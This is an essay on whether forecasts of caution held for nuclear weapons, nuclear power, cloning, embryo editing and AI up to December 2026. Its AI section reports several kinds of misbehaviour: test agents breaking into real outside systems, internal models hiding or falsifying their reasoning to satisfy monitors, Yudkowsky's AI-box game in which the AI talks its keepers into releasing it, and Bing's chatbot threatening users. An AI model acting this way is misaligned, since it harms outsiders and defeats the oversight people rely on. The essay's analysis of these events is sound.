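Kennedy gave his best-known warning at a press conference on 21 March 1963, which the American Presidency Project has transcribed. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also saw a possibility that 15, 20 or 25 nations would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

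People who quote this warning usually leave out its condition, "unless we are successful". Kennedy was answering a reporter who had asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests everywhere except underground, so the condition was partly met. "Failed" is still a fair verdict, because the treaty was weaker than Kennedy wanted and the number of nuclear powers was less than half what he feared.

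Kennedy's figures came from a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, according to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004). McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973 and many others could follow as it became cheaper. He estimated how long each country would need and how much it wanted the bomb. Of the eight, he rated only China's and Israel's desire for it above moderate, and only those two had it by 1973. The alarming total seems to have counted countries that could build a bomb, with little allowance for whether they wanted one.

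Three months after the press conference, American intelligence agencies were calmer, predicting no widespread proliferation over the next decade. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) lists eight countries besides France that could develop a working nuclear force within ten years. The analysts believed that only China had started a weapons programme, and they expected Israel to try. They wrote that only time and "self-imposed restraints" were holding back the other six. These restraints came from opposition at home or abroad, cost, and the lack of a strong reason to go ahead.

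| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 nuclear states by the end of 1964 | 5 |
| McNamara, February 1963 | Eight named countries might join by 1973 | 2 of the 8 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless talks succeed | 6 and 7 |
| CIA, June 1963 | No widespread proliferation in ten years | 2 new states |

These totals include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb but is widely considered to have had it since the 1960s, as Wellerstein notes in *Proliferation, Nuclear*. They also count India from its first test in 1974.

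Kennedy's warning was public, but the CIA kept its estimate secret for decades and was still releasing passages of it in 2026. Counting only the famous forecasts would therefore make the officials of 1963 look more alarmist than they were.

The calm estimate was unusual, though. Asterisk cites a survey by the scholar Moeed Yusuf, who found that the overwhelming majority of secret and academic studies from 1949 to 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. According to *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (Burr, 2005), American analysts in 1957 thought it nearly certain that a growing number of countries would get the bomb within a decade. Taken literally, that forecast was right, since France, China and Israel all got it. But the analysts also gave Japan an even chance. A year after India's test, the CIA listed ten more candidates. Only Pakistan,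 South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since then, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs.

Many forecasters assumed that the obstacles to building atomic weapons were technical. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making them once it was physically able to. Canada was already a counterexample. Its reactors were producing plutonium, it had more uranium than any other non-communist country except the United States, and CIA analysts thought it had chosen not to build a bomb.

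### Why so few countries built the bomb

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen started one, and ten ended up with weapons they could deliver. Most countries that started a programme finished it, so explaining why so few countries have nuclear weapons depends in large part on explaining why others never started.

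Cost is a weak explanation for why rich countries held back from building nuclear weapons. The CIA estimated that a minimal programme would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, and could then produce one or two small bombs a year. A force that could threaten the Soviet Union cost far more. By the end of 1962, France had spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it related to weapons. The cost of such a force might well have discouraged Sweden, but not a country with weaker enemies.

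The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the most disputed explanation for countries holding back. Countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and agreed to inspections. Sceptics argue that countries joined because they did not want the bomb anyway, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. The 1963 estimate supports the sceptics, because it describes several capable countries holding back five years before the treaty. Defenders reply that inspections make cheating riskier, and that no country has built a bomb while subject to them. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test. CSIS concludes that the treaty probably helped, although nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

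Alliances probably mattered more for West Germany and Japan, which relied on American protection. The CIA expected German interest in a bomb to rise if Germans began to doubt that protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work in the 1970s. The effect of a norm against having the bomb is harder to separate from these pressures, but such a norm would help explain why dozens of countries without a nuclear ally have shown no interest in nuclear weapons.

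Luck also played some part. Iraq had joined the treaty but ran a secret nuclear programme that inspectors missed, and it may have been less than a year from a test when it lost the Gulf War in 1991, which was fought over Kuwait and not the programme. Inspectors have since gained wider powers, but they still largely missed a Syrian reactor until Israel bombed it in 2007.

The forecasts may have helped to prevent what they predicted. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) describes the belief that civilian reactors would spread nuclear weapons as at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because governments that held this belief watched civilian programmes closely and threatened sanctions. In the mid-1960s, an American government committee similarly predicted that a major effort could halt or slow the spread, according to the State Department's *Report by the Committee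 on Nuclear Proliferation*, and this prediction held up. The committee also thought other countries were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers' arms race continued. The race continued for another two decades, but nearly all of those countries have forgone them so far.

Kennedy's forecast therefore failed partly because institutions were cautious. Most of that caution came from the nuclear powers, which feared what would happen if other countries had nuclear weapons. Many of the countries that chose not to build them also gave up less than Kennedy supposed, because they already had protection or had no enemy that a bomb would deter.

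Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Military stockpiles had grown by about 130 warheads in a year. DW reports that more governments are again relying on nuclear weapons for defence, including Finland and Sweden as new members of NATO. A country that relies on an ally's weapons instead of building its own is more exposed if the ally withdraws its protection.

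### Eighty years without use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and none has caused a nuclear explosion by accident. In December 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years unless countries restricted nuclear arms. The world's arsenals kept growing through that decade and until the mid-1980s.

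Fear of retaliation partly explains why countries have held back nuclear weapons, as it did with gas. But countries did use gas on enemies that had none, while the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Korea or North Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan. This isn't conclusive, because North Korea and North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies. Still, leaders who were losing or failing to win long wars did not use their most powerful weapon, which suggests that they also recoiled from its effects.

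Snow's forecast failed, but only narrowly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer talked him out of it. Because restraint depended on one officer in that case, eighty years of it is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

### Nuclear power

Official forecasts of nuclear power assumed, without saying so, that nobody would hold back. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, had earlier made forecasts that were too high and others that were too low. According to Time, it predicted in the 1950s that nuclear capacity would reach 2 gigawatts by 1960, and later had to admit that capacity would fall far short. In 1962 it projected 40 gigawatts by 1980, which was too low.

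Orders for nuclear plants then rose quickly. American utilities planned 30 new plants in the first nine and a half months of 1967, according to Resources for the Future's *Atomic Power Plants*, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept raising its projections. By early 1973 it expected about 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, slightly less than it had forecast before, supplying 56 percent of the country's electricity. In 2000 the United States had about 98 gigawatts, which supplied 20 percent.

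The commission's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of twelve for capacity but less than three for nuclear power's share of electricity. The share doesn't depend on how much electricity people use, so most of the error probably came from overestimating demand. Models from the early 1970s also drastically overestimated American energy use in 2000, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, because forecasters did not foresee the oil shocks later that decade or the energy savings that followed.

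Caution helps explain the rest of the shortfall. AI Impacts' case study blames safety rules for a tenfold rise in the cost of building an American plant. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. Regulation and public opposition then raised costs directly and also reduced the number of plants, so builders had less chance to learn how to build them more cheaply. On this account, much of the high cost was itself a result of caution.

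This probably gives caution too much credit. High interest rates and poor management also made plants expensive. The industry was in trouble before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame for its collapse. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a study of costs up to 1976, already describes a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story", and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1974. Fear of accidents had already tightened the rules, but slow growth in demand would have led to many cancellations anyway.

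Caution is easier to identify in nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its working plants. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to shut down its reactors, and closed the last three in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that countries lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by forgoing nuclear power, since the alternative was often coal. It is less clear who was tempted to build more plants, because most of the benefit would have been cleaner air for everyone, with little going to the companies building them.

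The American forecast failed mainly because people needed less electricity than expected, and to a lesser extent because regulators and the public were cautious.

Some of that caution is now receding. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, only a third of what the commission once expected by 2000. He also ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Italy's government drafted a law that year to allow nuclear power again.

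### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. They had taken the nucleus of an udder cell, put it into an egg with its nucleus removed, and implanted the resulting embryo in another sheep. Dolly was the only lamb they got from 277 such eggs.

Many people thought a human would soon be cloned. Lee Silver, a biologist at Princeton, argued in *Remaking Eden* (1997) that neither governments nor scientists could control the new reproductive technologies, because a global market would supply whatever parents wanted. Others planned to clone a human themselves. Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, said in January 1998 that he hoped to have a cloned pregnancy within 18 months. In 2001 the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos set a deadline of about two years. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect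 that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never produced the child or a DNA test.

Nobody has produced a verified human clone. Governments moved quickly to restrict human cloning. In March 1997 President Clinton barred federal money for it and asked privately funded scientists to hold off. Nineteen European countries signed a ban in January 1998. The US Congress never passed a ban, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to block attempts.

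For the first fifteen years or so, biological obstacles may have done more than these measures to prevent human cloning. Scientists did not obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They had implanted 79 embryos in 21 females to get two healthy babies. Few doctors would put women through a similar process, and the likely miscarriages and sick children were also the main reason for the bans.

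Demand for cloning was also small. Infertile couples already had test-tube fertilisation and donated eggs or sperm, so cloning offered a real advantage to very few people. Caution was one of three reasons the forecasts of a human clone failed, and it has probably become more important as the technical obstacles have shrunk.

### Editing embryos

Gene editing was different because it became easy first. CRISPR, a method from 2012 that cuts DNA at a chosen place, worked in human embryos by 2015. A change to an embryo can be heritable, meaning the person's children may inherit it.

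In December 2015 scientists from many countries met in Washington to discuss human gene editing. David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference forty years earlier, led the organising committee. The committee stated that making gene-edited babies would be irresponsible until the method was safe and society broadly agreed on its use, but that laboratory research could continue. This was advice, so it has no score, but a forecast that all scientists would follow it would have proved wrong within three years.

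In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls had little need of this, since doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. A third edited child was born in 2019.

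Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. Baltimore called it a failure of self-regulation. Several American researchers had known of He's plans but not reported them publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called for a global moratorium. That year the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for couples, but he did not go ahead after the health ministry called it premature.

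He Jiankui's experiment was enough to refute any forecast that everyone would hold back from heritable editing. The forecast that nobody would hold back was just as extreme, since thousands of laboratories could have edited an embryo and implanted it but did not. Almost all forecasts of either kind would fail if scored by their literal wording, so it is fairer to ask whether most of the people able to act held back, and for how long. Most did on heritable editing, and caution deserves more of the credit here than it does for cloning, because the first step was cheap and widely available. The risk of unintended changes to the DNA was a technical obstacle, but it stopped people only because they did not want to harm a child.

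Commercial interest may make this restraint harder to maintain. In 2025 at least three American companies said they were working on embryo editing: Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Preventive, which had raised about $30 million, said it would do research first and proceed only if it could show that the method was safe, but the company would be judging its own evidence. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Since the end of 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it has to renew that ban each year, and a company could go abroad. It is too early to judge Silver's forecast of a global market.

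## Artificial intelligence, 2000 to December 2026

AI companies have long judged for themselves whether their systems are safe enough, as the companies that want to edit embryos will. They have also published far more about how careful they intend to be than the makers of leaded petrol or CFCs did, nearly all of it since 2018. The earliest predictions of caution came from people who did not have powerful AI.

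### Keeping it in a box

In the early 2000s, people who discussed the dangers of a very intelligent AI often assumed that its makers would isolate it. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a typical proposal on a web page, which was to keep the AI in sealed hardware, with one channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. He thought the AI would persuade them to release it. He played the AI in two typed conversations that year, and both times the other player agreed to let it out. The players kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell how he persuaded them.

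The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in *The Singularity* (2010) that researchers build the first advanced AI systems inside simulated worlds. He conceded that a completely sealed simulation would be pointless, because people would want to see the results, and anything they could see would be information leaking out.

Both men were asking whether a box would hold. They gave much less attention to whether a company would bother to build one.

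Chalmers was giving advice, which can't be scored as a forecast. But the question Yudkowsky answered assumed that programmers would isolate a powerful AI, and as a forecast this was wrong. In December 2021 OpenAI researchers described WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the live web. They judged GPT-3 too weak to do much harm, but warned that the risk would grow with more capable models. By early 2023 internet access had become a selling point. In February Microsoft put a chatbot based on the much stronger GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, and in March OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services.

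In April 2023 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, wrote in Time that people were not supposed to teach powerful AI to write code, connect it to the internet, give the public an interface for building it into their own software, or start an arms race. He complained that the industry had done all of these things.

The four items on this list are advice, like Bill Joy's call for relinquishment, not failed predictions. Only people who expected the companies to follow the advice were wrong, and they are harder to find in print because they usually didn't state that expectation.

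### Tested before use

Steven Pinker predicted in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that engineers would test AI before implementing it and would keep adjusting it for safety.

Predictions of caution toward AI mostly held up. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, and the leading companies came to publish a safety report with each major model. Companies also adjusted their products when problems appeared. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with Bing's chatbot within days after it began threatening users and declaring its love for them.

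Companies did not always publish safety reports when they released models, however. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. A company that hasn't published a report may still have run safety tests, but outsiders have to take its word for that.

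Pinker's forecast also assumed that testing is safe. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into real outside systems during tests at several companies, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August and Anthropic in September. His forecast held in part, because the companies were testing before release as he had said they would, but the tests led to the break-ins.

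In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the narrower forecast that AI would take decades to spread where mistakes could do serious harm, because regulators and the organisations themselves would insist on reliability. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's own tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

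The example partly undercuts the forecast, since hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the tool before independent researchers checked it. Customers in dangerous lines of work can also want fewer limits than the maker does. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that nobody would use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's restraint did it real harm, but the caution came from the supplier, and the user resisted it. The forecast still has decades to run, so it remains unresolved.

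### OpenAI's assurances

OpenAI made one of the earliest assurances by an AI company in its charter, which the programmer Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. It expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

The company acted on this within a year. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full one in November. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size or training in its technical report, citing safety and competition. The forecast about publishing held, although competition would probably have produced much of the same secrecy.

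Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles* (2026), but says it led the company to discover iterative deployment, the release of successively stronger models so that people can learn from each. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He says the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts thought it sensible given what people knew then. Brundage's account fits the dates better. OpenAI was cautious in 2019, whether or not it needed to be.

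Altman gave his fullest assurance in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that the company was becoming "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models" as it approached AGI, and that it would operate as if the risks were existential. He planned to do this mainly by releasing models gradually, to give governments and the public time to adjust while the stakes were fairly low and to avoid having only one chance to get things right.

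Releasing successive models to the public is an unusual form of caution because it consists largely of selling the product. A serious argument for it is that if a company keeps its models secret for years, the public will eventually encounter a much more powerful system with no experience of weaker ones. But each release also shows competitors what is possible and helps fund the next model, so the policy may shorten the time it is meant to give the public to adapt.

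In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander was unconvinced by the company's statement and compared it to one from an oil company that regrets nothing, plans to keep drilling, and promises to do an amazing job on climate change later. He asked whether profits would bias OpenAI towards waiting for a final proof of danger that would never come. DuPont's pledge on CFCs had raised much the same worry.

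OpenAI did release its models gradually, so that part of the assurance held. The rest has fared less well:

- In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, and one of its leaders, Jan Leike, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
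- Altman had cited a cap on investors' returns as protection against reckless deployment. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, though its nonprofit foundation kept formal control. The restructured company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. That is weaker evidence, since a mission statement can change without any change in conduct.
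- Altman thought it important for companies like his to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and said OpenAI would say more that year. Outside evaluators did test several of its models, usually for a short time and on the company's terms, which is less than an audit.

In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Altman also predicts that more capable models will need more granular deployment, and says he is increasingly worried about how to deploy them. The prediction held in 2026. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in November Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

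### The pause that did not happen

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that Musk and hundreds of other people in technology signed. It asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not agree quickly (quoted in Bailey, 2023, *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*).

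The letter was a request, so its failure does not count against its signatories, but others predicted whether it would succeed. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, wrote within days that there was no realistic way to stop every team from building larger language models unless governments intervened. Bill Gates told Reuters in April that he did not understand who could stop or whether every country would agree to stop. Ng's forecast held. Google was training its Gemini models that spring to compete with GPT-4, and Musk announced xAI in July.

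Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In November he told the Financial Times that work on it had begun. OpenAI may therefore have come close to doing what the letter asked without agreeing to it. This is poor evidence of caution, because Altman criticised the letter and training a new flagship model takes long preparation anyway.

One government, Italy's, intervened almost at once. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after making changes. The authority acted because of concerns about privacy and children's access, not to slow the development of AI.

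Bailey argued against the pause by listing failed prophecies, such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate of three-to-one odds against human survival. Because these were forecasts of disaster, they are weak evidence about whether institutions would be careful. Russell may have been wrong about nuclear war partly because governments feared it as much as he did.

Some people worried that there would be too much caution. In September 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, published *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He argued that a temporary halt might become permanent, that enforcing one would take an alarming amount of global control, and that supporters of a short pause should take this risk seriously. No country had imposed even a six-month halt on training by December 2026, but Barnett was warning of a possibility and set no date,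 so his warning has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

Three years later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the pause idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argued that the models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

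He has a point about technical research. But under the letter's proposal, laboratories would also have used the time to agree on shared safety rules, audited by independent experts. That work did not require more capable models, and the industry was still doing it at the end of 2026.

### Promises with conditions

OpenAI's charter made a much more demanding promise than its remark about publishing. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety.

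This commitment is more precise than most conditional ones, but someone still has to estimate the rival's chances and decide whether it deserves trust. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so in practice OpenAI would decide. By September 2026 the media scholar Dave Karpf thought Anthropic, which presents itself as the most safety-conscious of the leading companies, was winning the race. Several well-known researchers also considered AGI likely within a few years. OpenAI has not said the condition is met.

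Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) points out that Altman's principles of April 2026 do not repeat OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival. In them, OpenAI says only that it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Willison noticed that another AGI clause, which would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, appeared to end the day after the principles came out. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise. Whether OpenAI would keep it remains an open question, but leaving it out of the new principles is evidence against it.

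At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, committed to publishing safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define the level at which it considered a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

The sixteen companies partly kept their promise to publish. Most met the Paris deadline in some form, but several published nothing in time and xAI offered only a draft. It is still unclear whether they will keep their promise not to build a model that they cannot keep below a threshold, because each company sets its own threshold and none has announced that it had such a model.

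In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises, which the companies made to the White House from July 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83 percent. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17 percent, but this probably understates what the companies did, because they have good reasons not to describe their security in public.

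Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the strictest of these commitments. It sorted models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic committed to pausing training or withholding a model if the model became capable enough to need the next level of safeguards before they were ready.

The policy had an effect at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make biological or chemical weapons. The company acted without proof that the model was that dangerous, which put the burden of proof on those claiming it was safe, the reverse of Robert Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol.

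The original commitment held in part, but the promise to stop did not last. In February 2026 Time reported that the third version of Anthropic's policy no longer included the pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready in advance. Anthropic said that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors went ahead. That may be true, but it was equally true in 2023, and a pledge that holds only if competitors make it too is not the one Anthropic originally made.

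Rohin Shah, who works for Google, responds to all this by trusting companies that promise less. He told 80,000 Hours that Google is "very paranoid about commitments" and that critics had called its first safety framework weak because it never used the word "commit". But he said the framework described what Google would do more accurately than Anthropic's policy described what Anthropic would do. His view favors his employer, though the history of Anthropic's policy supports it. Counting kept promises is also an unreliable measure if a company can improve its score by promising very little.

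Shah recommended two alternatives to commitments: outside evaluators with enough access to see in detail what a company does, and public scorecards that companies would compete to top. Nine months later, Anthropic promised something close to that kind of outside evaluation.

### The companies ask for limits

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, arguing that AI had been helping to build its own successors since roughly that summer and that the break-ins showed what a more capable group of agents might do. Under his plan, Anthropic would first give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to what employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

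Amodei stressed that this did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing was different from stopping, as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

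Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that every company observes benefits the leader, so the leader's support for one is weaker evidence of caution than support from a company that is behind. Altman's support is therefore somewhat stronger evidence. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

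On 30 November OpenAI went further than Altman had in September. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

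OpenAI also said that it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to concentrate on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. This is restraint in the strict sense, because the company could have carried on and says that waiting put it at a disadvantage. The pause is also relevant to Altman's promise in February 2023 that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers began to outweigh the benefits. The company has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Whether they amount to a significant change will depend on what it releases in 2027, so this promise can't be judged yet either.

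Alexander's 2023 suspicion was about half right. OpenAI became noticeably more cautious only after its own agents attacked outsiders, but it did not wait for a catastrophe.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, others wanted to stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Neither company had announced a decision to withhold a particular model permanently. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

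Keeping a model unreleased is also a weak form of restraint. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, so the company was already getting value from the model. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and unreleased models were involved in some of the worst incidents.

### Shah's forecast so far

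These events are the best evidence yet on Shah's 2019 forecast that researchers would see failures early and fix the causes. He told AI Impacts that he found it hard to imagine an AI deceiving people disastrously without an earlier, milder deception that somebody would notice and investigate.

The first half of this prediction appears to have held up. Models did mislead people in tests, evaluators noticed, and METR and Anthropic published investigations within weeks or months of the break-ins. It is less clear that anyone has fixed the causes. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them, and that nobody had found a technical way to control these models.

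Shah was probably too optimistic about competition. Asked whether it would push companies to build more powerful AI despite safety failures, he said this seemed "somewhat untrue", since a disaster would hurt the winner of the race too. But the risk of disaster gives a company reason to hold back only if it believes that holding back makes the disaster less likely. A company that fears a disaster may still go ahead if it expects a rival to build the same system a few months later. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for weakening its policy, and OpenAI now argues that a company that holds back alone may lose ground.

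Shah's optimism was also conditional. It depended mostly on gradual progress, and he said he would be far more worried if AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week. Nothing that abrupt has happened, but Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development describes a move in that direction. Shah's forecast about the care AI developers would take has partly held so far, but it can't be fully judged yet because he was talking about systems more powerful than any that exist.

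### What governments did

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had said it created no licensing requirement and had only asked companies to give the government early access to their models voluntarily. Lawfare, a national security law publication, argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal is evidence that a government would act on AI, but because it was ordered, it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held the models back by itself.

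The European Union has more formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regulators may make little use of such powers; the American review panel for dangerous pathogens examined three projects in five years. On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the testing in which the break-ins occurred.

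In September 2026 AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as Altman had called for in 2023, by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are set.

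## How often predictions of caution held

Many of the AI companies' promises are still unresolved, so a base rate has to come from older technologies. The table lists 26 predictions of caution made between 1899 and 2018 about technologies other than AI. "Conditional" means a conditional commitment, and "forecast" means a prediction about other people's conduct.

| Date | Who | Type | Caution predicted | Verdict |
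|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1899 | States at The Hague | Assurance | Non-use of gas shells | Failed |
| July 1914 | Penrose-Fitzgerald | Forecast | Non-use of submarines against merchant ships | Failed |
| July 1914 | Henderson | Forecast | Non-use of submarines against neutral ships | Failed |
| May 1925 | Kehoe | Conditional | Withdrawal of leaded petrol if anyone shows a danger | Failed |
| May 1925 | Cumming | Forecast | Withdrawal of leaded petrol without compulsion | Failed |
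| January 1926 | Leaded petrol committee | Forecast | Monitoring of the public's health | Failed |
| 1926 | Ethyl's president | Assurance | Self-regulation under the draft safety rules | Held in part |
| 1939 | Britain, France, Germany | Assurance | Non-use of gas in war | Held |
| June 1963 | CIA | Forecast | Non-use: few new nuclear states in ten years | Held |
| Mid-1960s | US proliferation committee | Forecast | Non-use: a major effort could slow the bomb's spread | Held |
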